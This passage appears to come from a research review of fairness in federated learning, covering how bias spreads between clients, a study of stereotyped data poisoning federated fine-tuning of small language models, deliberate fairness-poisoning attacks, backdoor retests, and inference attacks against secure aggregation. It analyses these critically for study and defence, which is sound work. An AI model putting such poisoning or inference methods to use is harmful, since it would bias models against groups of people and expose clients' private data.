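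Chang and Shokri then changed these weights by hand in the finished federated model:

| Multiply the weights on sex by | Equalized odds gap | Demographic parity gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.067 | 0.779 |
| 1 (no change) | 0.198 | 0.217 | 0.785 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

Cutting the weights to a tenth removed about three-quarters of the equalized odds gap and lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. Changing other weights in the same layer had little effect on the gap.

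This shows where the gap comes from, but less about how it got there. The model can use the sex input only through these weights, so shrinking them is close to deleting sex from the records. Shrinking them should also make a local or pooled model use sex less. The stronger evidence that bias spreads is that biased clients enlarged these weights and fair clients shrank them.

The repair also works only if sex is an input, and often it is not. Lenders may not be allowed to use it, and many will leave it out even where they could. A model can then learn the same pattern from other inputs, such as occupation or working hours. The weights on those inputs also carry information needed for prediction, so the repair can't simply divide them by ten. Chang and Shokri leave this case to future work.

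They tested a repair that clients can make before training. Each client weights its records by their combination of sex and label, so that more common combinations no longer count for more in training. This reweighting cut the federated gap by sex from 0.198 to 0.045, while accuracy fell from 78.5% to 78.1%. The reduction is much larger than the 0.021 difference between pooled and federated training. But the gap by race barely changed, going from 0.514 to 0.521. Reweighting by race instead cut the race gap to 0.367 and left the gap by sex almost unchanged. The clients in a federation have to agree on which groups to protect, and Chang and Shokri found that many clients had a narrow gap on one attribute and a wide one on the other.

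### Did correcting for drift help?

If client drift caused the excess bias, an algorithm that corrects for drift should remove it. Chang and Shokri tried five alternatives to FedAvg on the income task and describe the results as similar. That is true of four, which had equalized odds gaps by sex of 0.203 (FedNova), 0.199 (FedProx), 0.201 (FedOpt) and 0.200 (Mime).

SCAFFOLD is the exception, with a gap of only 0.099, but its accuracy was 69.5%, worse than the 73.8% that clients achieved alone. A model that has learned little can have a narrow gap, for example because it predicts a low income for almost everyone. The result also varied a lot from run to run, with a standard deviation of 0.047. SCAFFOLD corrects for drift the most directly of the five, so its failure here is unfortunate.

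FedNova could hardly have made a difference, because it corrects for clients taking unequal numbers of local steps, and here every client took the same number. FedProx and Mime are more informative. FedProx penalises local models that move far from the global model, and Mime is meant to imitate centralized training. Neither narrowed the gap, although both reached about the same accuracy as FedAvg. This suggests that drift is not the whole cause, but a SCAFFOLD run that trained properly would be much better evidence.

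### Attempts to repeat the result

No other group seems to have published the full comparison of local, pooled and federated training on these census tasks. The closest work is *When the Server Steps In* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which used the same division into 51 clients to test a correction method against a baseline of ordinary FedAvg. For income prediction, the baseline model had an equalized odds gap between the sexes of 0.061, less than a third of Chang and Shokri's 0.198. Its accuracy was also lower, at 74.9% compared with 78.5%.

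On the other two tasks, the papers agree closely if we assume that Yu and colleagues swapped two labels. Yu and colleagues' "employment" model has an accuracy of 71.0% and a gap by sex of 0.026, compared with 70.9% and 0.029 for Chang and Shokri's health insurance model. Their "health" model has 82.4% and 0.056, compared with 82.3% and 0.059 for Chang and Shokri's employment model. Such a close match on both tasks is unlikely to be chance.

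The income gap is therefore the one that did not reproduce, and the claim about federated learning mostly depends on it. A difference in training may explain this. As Yu and colleagues describe their procedure, each client computes one gradient on one batch per round, over 100 rounds, while Chang and Shokri's clients took 32 steps per round. With a single step there is no client drift, so in theory the gap should be smaller. But far fewer steps also mean a less trained model, and the lower accuracy suggests that this mattered. We cannot separate the two explanations without a pooled model trained in the same way.

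### Medical records

Chang and Shokri also ran a small experiment on photographs of skin lesions from four medical centres. Each centre contributed 1,500 training images, and the model chose among nine diagnoses. The fairness gap, here the difference in accuracy between men and women, averaged 0.029 across the four centres with local training, 0.040 with pooled training and 0.075 with FedAvg.

These numbers are consistent with the headline finding, but the federated model was also less accurate at every centre than the centre's own model. At one centre, its accuracy was 53.6%, compared with 71.7% for the local model. Chang and Shokri suspect that client drift made the training unstable. A hospital would have little reason to use such a model, so the result shows what can happen when federated training goes wrong but is weaker evidence about the fairness of a federated model that works.

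The second medical case had a different result. In *FairFML*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) used records of 7,425 cardiac arrests outside hospital in North America to predict which patients would leave hospital with good neurological function. They divided the patients into four or six artificial sites that differed in either racial mix or age. They used logistic regression, a simple model with a single best solution. They measured equalized odds gaps by gender and averaged them over the sites.

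| How the sites differ | Local | Pooled | FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and ethnicity, four sites | 0.135 | 0.123 | 0.119 |
| Age, four sites | 0.118 | 0.126 | 0.123 |
| Race and ethnicity, six sites | 0.121 | 0.124 | 0.116 |
| Age, six sites | 0.142 | 0.155 | 0.146 |

The FedAvg gap is slightly narrower than the pooled gap in all four rows. For demographic parity, FedAvg did better than pooled training in two cases and worse in two. FedAvg had a narrower equalized odds gap than local training when the sites differed by race and a wider one when they differed by age.

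None of these differences means much. Only about 11% of the patients had a good outcome, so with six sites each test set contains about 40 such patients. If 40% of them are women, as in the full data, that is about 16 women, and one patient changes the women's rate by about six percentage points. The four rows also reuse the same 7,425 patients, so they are not four independent experiments. The data rule out a very large penalty from federation in this setting, but not a small one.

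The model had a gender gap of around 0.12 even though gender was not among its inputs. The gap must have come through differences in the inputs it did have, which were age, the cause of the arrest, whether anyone witnessed it, the first heart rhythm, whether a bystander gave resuscitation, the response time and the use of adrenaline. The model had this gap with all three kinds of training, so there was bias that could spread, but no sign that federation made it worse.

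The type of model may explain part of the contrast with the income task. A logistic regression has few parameters, and federated training can often recover nearly the same solution as pooled training. In *Concordance and validity of federated versus centralized analyses in treatment-resistant depression*, the federated and pooled logistic regressions both had a C-statistic, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, of 64.6%. The income task showed that models with the same overall performance can have different fairness gaps, but two models with nearly the same coefficients cannot differ much in how they treat groups.

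Evidence from medicine remains thin. Of the 38 studies reviewed in *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics*, 32 address fairness in some way, but half of the 38 deal with fairness between institutions, which is a separate matter. In *FairFedMed*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) call research on fairness between patient groups in federated medicine limited, and present their own benchmark as the first. The benchmark has images from 16,681 eye patients, divided into three artificial sites, and chest X-rays from two real sources.

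Evidence is more limited for finance. Papers on this subject often use loan approval as their example, but there seems to be no published comparison of the fairness gaps of local, pooled and federated models on real loan records.

### Language models

The studies so far trained small models from scratch or fitted simple ones. Companies may also want to fine-tune a language model together, continuing to train an already trained model on their own text. *Investigating Social Bias Propagation in Federated Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when some of that text contains stereotypes.

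The experiment had three clients, which all took part in five rounds and went through their data twice in each. A clean client trained on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions with answers written by GPT-4. A biased client trained on stereotyped answers about gender, race, religion and other characteristics. The four models were LLaMA 3, Mistral, Phi 3 and Gemma 2, which are old by current standards and also small, with between two and eight billion parameters.

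Zhao and colleagues measured bias with two tests. CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model prefers the more stereotyped of two sentences. StereoSet makes a similar comparison between words that fill a blank. A model without a preference would score 50% on either test. The table shows how far each model's scores were from 50% when the clients used FedAvg, with CrowS-Pairs first and StereoSet second. Higher numbers mean more bias.

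| Model | Before fine-tuning | No biased clients | One of three | Two of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 | 19.72 / 17.79 | 18.24 / 17.62 | 21.06 / 19.14 | 19.83 / 18.05 | 20.29 / 18.55 |
| Mistral | 18.91 / 14.94 | 17.75 / 14.98 | 19.79 / 17.34 | 18.89 / 16.12 | 18.87 / 15.46 |
| Phi 3 | 17.04 / 12.29 | 16.67 / 12.43 | 18.82 / 13.68 | 18.19 / 12.81 | 17.51 / 13.14 |
| Gemma 2 | 15.46 / 17.66 | 14.35 / 16.98 | 17.52 / 20.23 | 16.89 / 19.16 | 17.31 / 19.36 |

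One biased client in three raised every bias score 0.9 to 2.6 points above the original model's. Most of the measured bias was already in the original model. LLaMA 3, for example, started 19.72 points from neutral on CrowS-Pairs, and the biased client added 1.34. One point on that test is about 15 of its roughly 1,500 sentence pairs.

The effect looks somewhat larger, between 1.25 and 3.25 points, if the baseline is the model that three clean clients produced. That baseline better isolates the biased client's effect, because clean fine-tuning alone lowered most of the scores. The smaller figures are the relevant ones for someone deciding whether to use the fine-tuned model instead of the original.

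More biased clients did not produce more bias. With FedAvg, one biased client gave a worse score than two or three did in every row, on both tests. Across all three algorithms in the study, one was worse than three in 19 of 24 comparisons. Zhao and colleagues suggest that conflicting signals from biased and clean data are hard for the model to reconcile. This is possible, since a model's behaviour does not have to change in proportion to its parameters. But they do not test this, and they report averages of three runs without the spread between them. Until someone explains or reproduces the pattern, the results are weak support for any rule about how bias grows with the share of biased clients.

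### Which algorithm spreads less, and is pooling safer?

Zhao and colleagues conclude that FedAdam spreads the least bias. FedAdam works like FedAvg on the clients, but the server applies the average update with an adaptive optimizer that also uses information from earlier rounds. Its bias scores are usually the lowest, but they are also low when all the clients are clean, so the level of bias is a poor measure of how much bias one client adds.

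Replacing one of three clean clients with a biased one raised CrowS-Pairs scores by an average of 3.7 points with FedAdam and 2.5 with FedAvg. On StereoSet, the increases were 1.3 points with FedAdam and 2.1 with FedAvg. FedAdam produced less biased models in these experiments, but it did not clearly limit the influence of a biased client.

The study also includes fine-tuning without a federation, which allows a rough comparison with pooled training. When all the data were biased, full fine-tuning gave a higher bias score than FedAvg in six of eight comparisons, the opposite of what Chang and Shokri found on income. But when all the data were clean, full fine-tuning gave a lower score than FedAvg in seven of eight. On CrowS-Pairs, clean fine-tuning lowered LLaMA 3's bias score from 19.72 to 13.69, while FedAvg lowered it only to 18.24.

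The simplest explanation is that ordinary fine-tuning changed the models more than FedAvg did, which made them better or worse depending on the data. The researchers ran fine-tuning with a software library's default settings and did not match the amount of training to the five federated rounds. FedAvg may look safer on biased data in this comparison only because it changed the models less.

Zhao and colleagues also tested Phi 3 with different levels of client participation. They kept three clients with biased data and increased the total number of clients from three to five and then ten, with three taking part in each round. Bias fell slightly as participation fell. With FedAvg, the CrowS-Pairs score fell from 17.51 at full participation to 16.71 at 30%. The researchers suggest that partial participation adds helpful randomness, but the share of clients with biased data also fell, from all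 of them to three in ten, so fewer biased updates per round could explain the result just as well.

### Biased and clean data at the same client

In practice, a company is unlikely to hold only stereotyped text, so Zhao and colleagues also gave every client a mixture in which either a third or two-thirds of the examples were biased. They report that this raised scores by 5% to 7% compared with keeping biased and clean data at separate clients, for all models and algorithms.

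The paper's tables contradict this for FedAdam. With a third of the data biased, LLaMA 3 scored 20.60 on CrowS-Pairs when every client had a mix of biased and unbiased data, and 20.86 when one client held all the biased data. Phi 3 scored 16.52 and 18.03 in the same two settings. Across four models, two tests and two proportions of biased data, the mixed setting had the lower score in all 16 comparisons, by an average of 0.7 points.

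For FedAvg and FedProx, the paper supports the claim mainly with a chart, but it gives exact scores for one comparison. LLaMA 3 with FedProx scored 21.26 on CrowS-Pairs with separate data and 21.36 with mixed data, an increase of less than half a percent.

Zhao and colleagues explain the supposed increase by saying that aggregation can identify and balance a clearly biased client more easily than several slightly biased ones. But FedAvg averages all the updates it receives without identifying biased clients, and the comparison did not include the paper's separate method for giving those clients less weight.

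## What happens when a client makes the model biased on purpose?

The states in Chang and Shokri's census experiments spread bias just by training on their own residents' records. In fairness poisoning, a client widens the fairness gap on purpose while keeping the global model's accuracy about the same, so that checking accuracy alone won't reveal the problem.

A model can become more biased without becoming less accurate, because accuracy counts all errors equally, whichever group they affect. The invented lender from the first section gets 158 of its 200 decisions right. If someone changes the model to approve six more good borrowers from group A and six fewer from group B, it still gets 158 right, but the demographic parity gap rises from 0.26 to 0.38 and the equal opportunity gap from 0.10 to 0.35.

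Under the definition in *Fairis* (Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues, 2026), the attacker's own model must stay within a set distance of the accuracy it would have had without the attack. The paper's tests set that distance at five percentage points. Other researchers check the accuracy of the global model instead, which is an easier condition to meet because averaging with honest clients can hide a poor model.

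### False records and false updates

A client can bias the model by falsifying either its records or the update it sends. If it changes labels or group membership in its records and then trains as usual, the update is still one that some set of records would produce. Falsifying the update directly lets the client send any numbers. On a phone this requires breaking into the device, so Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, expect attackers to be able to do it on far fewer clients than they can falsify records on.

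*GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of falsifying group membership in COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. A fifth of the clients swapped the recorded racial group of the people in their data. Under FedAvg, the equal opportunity gap rose from 0.118 to 0.193 when clients had similar data, and from 0.152 to 0.409 when their data differed. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in both cases. The gap widened even though the clients were reweighting their records to reduce bias.

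Swapping groups would not necessarily widen the gap. If honest clients' records favour one group, swapped records favour the other, and averaging could cancel some of the bias. Li and colleagues report the gap as an absolute value, so the rise could be a stronger form of the existing bias or a new bias in the opposite direction.

### Who would want to do this?

*EAB-FL* (Meerza and Liu, 2024) suggests several motives for biasing a model on purpose. A seller might want a shopping site to recommend some products over others, someone might want a lending model to favour or disadvantage a particular group, and an opponent of a criminal justice system might want to discredit it. *Attacks on Fairness in Federated Learning* (Rance and Svoboda, 2023) describes a hypothetical case in which drug companies train a shared model and one of them tries to make it work well only for its own drug.

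All of these are hypothetical. Rance and Svoboda point out that a company that just wants a good model for its own drug could train one alone, so its gain from the attack is the harm to its competitors. A bank that poisoned a lending model might hope its rivals would face discrimination complaints, but it would receive the same global model and would have to avoid using it on its own customers.

### One malicious client in ten

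*Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning* (Kasyap, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed measurements. Ten clients trained a small neural network for 50 rounds, and one or two of them optimized for a wider fairness gap as well as for accuracy. The researchers tested five datasets and seven aggregation rules and averaged ten runs of each experiment.

The table gives the demographic parity gap on Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income, with accuracy in brackets. The records were distributed at random, so the honest clients had similar data.

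| Aggregation rule | No attack | One malicious client | Two malicious clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.371 (0.708) | 0.443 (0.724) | 0.498 (0.713) |
| Median | 0.387 (0.724) | 0.408 (0.720) | 0.425 (0.721) |
| FairFed | 0.368 (0.708) | 0.442 (0.723) | 0.498 (0.714) |
| FairTrade | 0.020 (0.708) | 0.049 (0.700) | 0.084 (0.697) |

With FedAvg, one malicious client added 0.072 to the gap, and accuracy went up slightly. Most of the gap was there before the attack.

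With the median, a robust aggregation rule that takes the middle value of each parameter, the increase was less than a third as large. FairFed, which weights clients by the fairness scores they report, did no better than FedAvg. FairTrade, which builds a fairness constraint into local training, had by far the narrowest gap. One malicious client more than doubled that gap, but it was still less than a seventh of FedAvg's gap with no attacker.

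The effect of one malicious client under FedAvg was smaller on the other four datasets:

| Dataset | Gap, no attack | One malicious client | Two malicious clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.003 | 0.042 | 0.077 |
| Default | 0.108 | 0.129 | 0.201 |
| Bank | 0.099 | 0.108 | 0.135 |
| KDD | 0.150 | 0.186 | 0.193 |

Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point with one attacker, except on KDD, where it fell from 0.908 to 0.881.

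One reason to be cautious about these numbers is that the models were weak even without an attack. Adult has three negative labels for every positive one, so a model that always answered "no" would be right 75% of the time, but FedAvg without an attack was right only 70.8% of the time. On four of the five datasets, it did worse than always giving the more common answer. The models may have been poorly trained, or the researchers may have put extra weight on the rarer label. Either way, an attacker can probably widen the gap without losing accuracy more easily when the model has this much room for improvement.

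The measurements may also be noisy. Krum, a rule that uses only one client's update in each round, had a gap of 0.267 on Adult without an attack and 0.383 with one malicious client. That increase of 0.116 is larger than FedAvg's 0.072, yet Kasyap and colleagues say that Krum did not pick the malicious client's model. If so, something else must have caused the increase, such as a change in which honest client Krum picked. Kasyap and colleagues do not report the spread between runs, so it is hard to know how much of FedAvg's increase could also have another cause.

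### The 90% increase

Kasyap and colleagues say in their abstract that the attack increases bias by up to 90%, even with a single malicious client. Trivedi and colleagues repeat the figure. The 90% comes from FairTrade on the KDD dataset, where the gap rose from 0.001 to 0.010.

The usual way to calculate a percentage increase is to divide the rise by the starting value, which would give 900%. Kasyap and colleagues divide by the final value:

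$$\frac{0.010-0.001}{0.010}=90\%$$

Neither percentage is very useful because the starting value is so close to zero. The attack widened the gap in favourable predictions by less than one percentage point, and the resulting gap was a fifteenth of FedAvg's gap on the same data without an attack.

Elsewhere, the method of calculating percentages makes the effect look smaller. The paper reports the rise from 0.371 to 0.443 as 16.25% because it divides by the new gap, but the rise is 19.4% of the original gap. Dividing by the new gap also means that no increase can reach 100%. The absolute change, 0.072, is easier to interpret.

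### Larger effects, but lower accuracy

The attack had a much larger effect when Kasyap and colleagues divided the data among clients by an attribute instead of at random. With FedAvg, one malicious client raised the demographic parity gap from 0.314 to 0.591. Two raised it to 0.986, so the model gave the favourable prediction to nearly everyone in one group and almost nobody in the other.

Accuracy fell from 0.723 to 0.596 with one malicious client and to 0.503 with two. Drops this large no longer fit the definition of fairness poisoning, and anyone who tested the model would notice them. With one malicious client, the median limited the gap to 0.415, but accuracy still fell by eight percentage points. With two malicious clients, the gap reached 0.946.

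Rance and Svoboda's earlier attack had the same problem, but more severely. With one malicious client among ten, an image classifier stayed above 90% accuracy on the two classes the attacker cared about, but overall accuracy dropped from 91% to 19%. Rance and Svoboda also measured fairness between classes of images, not groups of people.

### Does the attack repeat?

Meerza and Liu's EAB-FL showed earlier that an attacker could widen the gap between groups of people with only a modest loss of accuracy. The malicious client trains normally, then adjusts its model to perform worse for one group. On the Adult dataset, when each participating client had a 20% chance of being malicious, the demographic parity gap by race rose from 0.27 to 0.44 under FedAvg, while accuracy fell from 83% to 80%.

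They found a similar effect on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. The equal opportunity gap by gender rose from 0.23 to 0.41, but it is unclear how many malicious clients this took. They give the probability of a client being malicious as 0.1 in their main results, but as 0.3 when they discuss the same increase.

Kasyap and colleagues ran EAB-FL on Adult with one malicious client in ten and found no effect under FedAvg. The demographic parity gap was 0.371 with and without the attack. This suggests that the original result depends heavily on the setup, but does not refute it, because they used a different network and half the original proportion of malicious clients.

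Trivedi and colleagues tested whether an attacker's own model could keep its accuracy. They made one of three clients malicious and tried four attack strengths. On a dataset of Taiwanese credit card customers, three of the four attacks stayed within the five-point limit. On a small German credit dataset, only the weakest attack did, and it barely widened the gap. On Adult, none did, and the attacker's accuracy differed from normal by 5.7 to 23.8 percentage points.

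The Adult result is compatible with the steady accuracy Kasyap and colleagues reported, because they measured the global model, in which nine honest clients dilute the attacker's errors. If the server can test the attacker's model separately, it may easily detect an attack that is invisible in the global model.

### How many phones could an attacker control?

In all these experiments, at least one client in ten was malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues, some of whom work at Google, argue that this is unrealistic for phones. They estimate that an attacker could falsify the data of at most 0.1% of clients, or the updates of at most 0.01%. Some earlier papers assumed 25%, which for Gboard would be about 250 million phones. At their figure of $25 for a cheap device, those phones would cost over $6 billion. Even 0.01% would be 100,000 phones, or $2.5 million before the cost of running them.

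A very small share of clients can still do damage if the server uses plain averaging. In one set of tests, false updates from 0.01% of clients cut accuracy on a handwriting task from 83.4% to 73.4%. With simple defences, such as a limit on the size of each update, accuracy fell by less than 1% in most settings, even when 1% of clients were malicious.

These estimates assume that the operator can keep out fake clients. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) prices a fake client at $1 and a compromised device at $100. In a network with 3,400 honest clients and a limit on update size, adding 179 fake clients cost $179 and reduced accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. Compromising 170 of the 3,400 clients cost $17,000 and reduced accuracy by 3.0 points. The realistic share of malicious clients therefore depends a lot on how well the operator checks who is joining.

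Attackers on phones also cannot count on being picked in any given round. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, criticise earlier experiments for putting a fixed number of malicious clients in every round. If the server picks ten clients at random from 100, an attacker must control 71 of the 100 to be 99% sure that at least four are picked. An attacker who controls ten would have none picked in about a third of rounds. In the three-bank example, the honest banks removed most of the bias in a single round without the biased client.

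That recovery may be slower in a neural network. Meerza and Liu attacked once, in round 230 of training on CelebA, and the gap stayed wide over many later rounds. However, they assumed every client in that round was malicious.

Chen and colleagues retested six backdoor attacks, which make a model misbehave only on certain inputs, selecting clients at random and making between 1% and 10% of all clients malicious. Several attacks still worked well on images and text, but the attacks were much less reliable on tables of records, the kind of data lenders use. One attack succeeded on tables only when the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed. Operators often have little protection against the attacks that work, as 11 of the 14 federated learning platforms in their survey had no listed defence against poisoning.

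### Could a bank or hospital do it?

The assumptions that are unrealistic for phones fit a consortium quite well. One member of a ten-bank consortium is 10% of the clients and can take part in every round. One member would be about 8% of a 13-institution group like Swift's trial, and 25% of the four-centre cancer alliance. It is unclear whether a member would bias the model on purpose, or whether an outsider could break into a member's systems to do so.

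Shejwalkar and colleagues consider false updates unlikely in consortia because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. They also found that false records had no effect on accuracy in consortia, even with plain averaging. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024) similarly found that accuracy fell by less than 0.2% when up to 5% of clients falsified their data. In its consortium setting, 5% means a single client.

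Contracts are a reasonable deterrent if the other members can prove a breach. That may be difficult with fairness poisoning, because a bank that sent a biased update could say, perhaps truthfully, that the bias came from its past lending decisions.

The reassuring results on false records also concern accuracy, which fairness poisoning is meant to leave unchanged. In the COMPAS experiment, false group membership more than doubled the gap when clients' data differed, while accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points. A benchmark that measured only accuracy would record this as a failed attack. In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 attacks against 17 defences in 2,040 settings, but they measured accuracy and the success of targeted attacks, not gaps between groups. No one seems to have published a measurement of fairness poisoning with as few malicious clients as Shejwalkar and colleagues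 consider realistic for phones.

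## What is hidden from the server?

Computing a fairness gap requires people's records, the group each person belongs to and the model's predictions about them. Two of the three gaps also require the true labels. A federated server has the global model but usually none of this data. If the clients use secure aggregation, the server can't see their individual updates either. The operator may still be able to measure overall accuracy, but it barely changes when a model gets much worse for a small group.

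### Records and sensitive attributes

The purpose of federated learning is to keep records away from the server, so the server cannot run the model on the records of its clients' customers or patients. The clients can do this themselves. In Trivedi and colleagues' proposed scheme, for example, each client computes an equal opportunity gap on its private data and sends the server only that number.

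The clients often do not know the sensitive attribute either. A lender may have its applicants' sex on file but not their race, and a keyboard app may have neither. In that case, the server would have the same problem even if it trained on every client's pooled records.

European Union data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health but not sex or age. A lender that wants to check for bias by ethnicity therefore needs a specific legal basis to use that information. Article 10(5) of the AI Act of 2024 allowed developers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used for credit scoring, to use special categories where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

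The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced Article 10(5) with a broader Article 4a. The change entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Article 4a also covers organisations that use high-risk systems they did not develop, and developers and users of other AI systems, but it does not oblige any of them to look for bias. The National Law Review reported that Europe's data protection authorities recommended in January that processing under these rules remain strictly necessary, and the final text keeps that condition.

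The high-risk rules now start in 2027 and 2028, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. Under the regulation's preamble, developers can use the new legal basis before then to prepare for the rules.

European Union law sets six conditions in Article 4a. The organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must limit reuse of the data, control and document who has access, delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, and record why it needed the data. It must also not send the data to other parties or let them access it, which is the condition that matters most for federated learning.

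A hospital could therefore use its own patients' ethnicity to check a shared model, but it apparently could not rely on Article 4a to send that information to the server. Federated learning fits this condition well because the data can stay at the hospital, but the server still doesn't receive them. It is less clear whether the hospital could send a summary, such as the model's error rate for each ethnic group. An error rate might be personal data if it is based on five patients, but arguably isn't if it is based on thousands.

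### How accuracy hides a small group

Suppose a model is right 95% of the time for a majority that makes up 90% of the people it serves, and 70% of the time for the remaining 10%. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%. If accuracy for the minority falls ten points to 60%, overall accuracy falls only one point, to 91.5%. If accuracy for the majority also rises by 1.1 points, overall accuracy stays at about 92.5%.

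A check that tolerates a four-point loss of overall accuracy would allow accuracy for this minority to fall from 70% to 30%.

Random variation makes small changes harder to notice. With 1,000 test records, the standard error of the overall accuracy is about 0.8 points, so a one-point fall could easily be chance. Among the 100 minority records alone, the standard error is about 4.6 points, so a ten-point fall is more than twice the standard error and gives stronger evidence of a real change. To measure that fall, the tester has to know which records belong to the minority.

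Separate accuracy figures from each client help if the minority is concentrated in a few places. If most minority patients attend one hospital, accuracy there will drop sharply. If they make up 10% of the patients at every hospital, accuracy falls by the same one point at each.

### How secure aggregation hides single updates

In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) designed a protocol for phones that train a keyboard model together. They were concerned that an update can reveal what someone typed. Common language models have at least one parameter for each word in the vocabulary, and training changes that parameter only if the word appears in the client's text. A server could therefore tell which words a person had used from which parameters changed. But FedAvg needs only the sum of the updates, so the server doesn't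 need to see them separately.

Suppose three clients have updates of 2, 5 and −1 for a single parameter. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Clients 1 and 2 share the mask 7, clients 1 and 3 share 4, and clients 2 and 3 share 3.

| Client | True update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
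| 1 | 2 | +7 + 4 | 13 |
| 2 | 5 | −7 + 3 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | −4 − 3 | −8 |
| Sum | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The masks cancel, so the server gets the correct sum. Masks this small would still let the server roughly estimate each client's update. The real protocol draws each mask from the full range of possible values and uses arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so each number a client sends looks completely random.

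If client 3 loses its connection before it sends anything, the server gets 13 + 1 = 14. The true sum for the other two clients is 7, and the extra 7 comes from the masks they share with client 3. Each client prepares for this by splitting the secret behind its masks into shares and giving one to every other client. A set number of shares is enough to rebuild the secret, and anyone with fewer learns nothing about it. The server can ask the remaining clients for their shares of client 3's secret, rebuild its masks and subtract them.

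If client 3 was only slow, its −8 may arrive after the server has learned its masks, and the server could then work out the true update, −8 + 4 + 3 = −1. To prevent this, each client also adds a mask of its own, which it shares out in the same way. If a client drops out, the others help the server rebuild the masks it has in common with them. If it finishes, they help rebuild its own mask instead. They never do both for the same client, so a late update stays hidden.

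The protocol still works if up to a third of the clients drop out. With about 1,000 clients and a million parameters, each client sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without masking. The protection assumes that the server follows the rules while trying to learn what it can. Phones cannot contact each other directly, so the server passes on their encryption keys. Bonawitz and colleagues accept that a server could get around the protection by cheating at this step.

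The median limited the attack in most of Kasyap and colleagues' experiments, but a server that sees only the sum cannot use it, because finding a median requires the separate values. Most defences against poisoning also need the separate values, according to Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023) in *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*.

### What a single update gives away

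Without secure aggregation, the server can examine each client's update. In the lending model that adds a weight $w$ to men's scores, training changes $w$ only if the branch's records include men. If a branch's update leaves $w$ unchanged, the branch probably has no male applicants.

The patterns are less obvious in real models, which have many parameters. In a common approach, the server collects its own data and divides it among simulated clients with known mixes of labels. It trains a model on each simulated client's data, records the updates, and then trains a second model to predict the mix from the update. *Fed-Listing* (2026) uses this approach to estimate how common each label is in a client's data from updates to the last layer of a graph neural network, a type of model for data such as social networks. The attack works better when more of the clients have only one label or lack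 a label entirely.

*Whispers of Data* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's accuracy on each label instead. A model usually generalises better on labels it has seen often, so changes in its accuracy on each label over the rounds give clues about the client's data. The paper tests this attack on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, facial expressions and news articles, and reports that it did better than earlier attacks.

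Ma and colleagues' method starts by estimating how many records the client has. The server trains simulated clients with different amounts of data until the size of their gradients matches the real client's. Ma and colleagues argue that small datasets produce noisier gradients, which are therefore smaller on average, but by their own formula noise makes gradients larger. The method may instead work because a client with more records takes more steps if it goes through all of them in each round, so its total update can be larger.

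These attacks estimate the mix of labels, not the mix of groups. A server might learn that a bank approved 30% of its applicants without learning whether it approved men more often. Similar methods can estimate the mix of groups, though. For example, *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) describes how an attacker can infer the ratio of men to women in the training data of a model that classifies people by race.

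An honest server could use such estimates to notice that a group is almost absent from the training data, but not to learn how a client treats the people it does serve. To use this method for an audit, the server also needs records that include sex, so that it can simulate clients with known shares of women. If those records have suitable labels, the server can measure the global model's fairness gap directly, without these estimates.

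The privacy risk depends on how many people the client's data describes. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that inferring a property of a whole dataset is usually a small risk, because the property doesn't describe any one person, but makes an exception for federated learning on phones, where one client's data may describe only the phone's owner. A server that learns that 60% of a hospital's patients are women learns little about any one patient, but the same method applied to a phone could reveal its owner's sex.

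### What the sum gives away

Secure aggregation hides individual updates within a round, but a server may be able to learn about them by comparing rounds. Suppose three clients' updates stay at 2, 5 and −1, but only two of the clients take part in each round. The server sees a sum of 7 from clients 1 and 2, a sum of 1 from clients 1 and 3, and a sum of 4 from clients 2 and 3. It can then solve these three equations for the three updates.

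Real updates change from round to round, so the equations hold only approximately. Kerkouche and colleagues simplified the problem by reducing each summed update to a few numbers related to the property they wanted to detect, then estimated each client's contribution to those numbers. They used this method to find which clients held a particular record and which were sabotaging the model's accuracy. The server follows the protocol throughout, so clients cannot detect the attack. The experiments did not cover group make-up or fairness poisoning.

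The attack works only if the server knows which clients took part in each round and the combination changes between rounds. If every bank takes part every time, the server gets only the total. Phones usually take part too rarely, and the server often cannot recognise them when they return. The attack is therefore most useful in a consortium whose members take turns.

In the three-bank example, the weight on sex fell sharply when the biased bank skipped a round. A server with a record of which bank was absent could link the drop to that absence without access to any individual update, but it could not distinguish a biased bank from one that just had unusual customers.

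The finished model can also reveal information about its training data. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025) presents a benchmark in which an attacker estimates the share of female patients in the medical conversations used to fine-tune a language model. For one attack, the researchers chose seven shares between 20% and 80% and trained five or six models at each, to learn how word frequencies in the models' output vary with the share. Secure aggregation cannot prevent this because the server has the finished model. In a federation, however, the estimate would describe all the clients' data together.

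### What added noise hides

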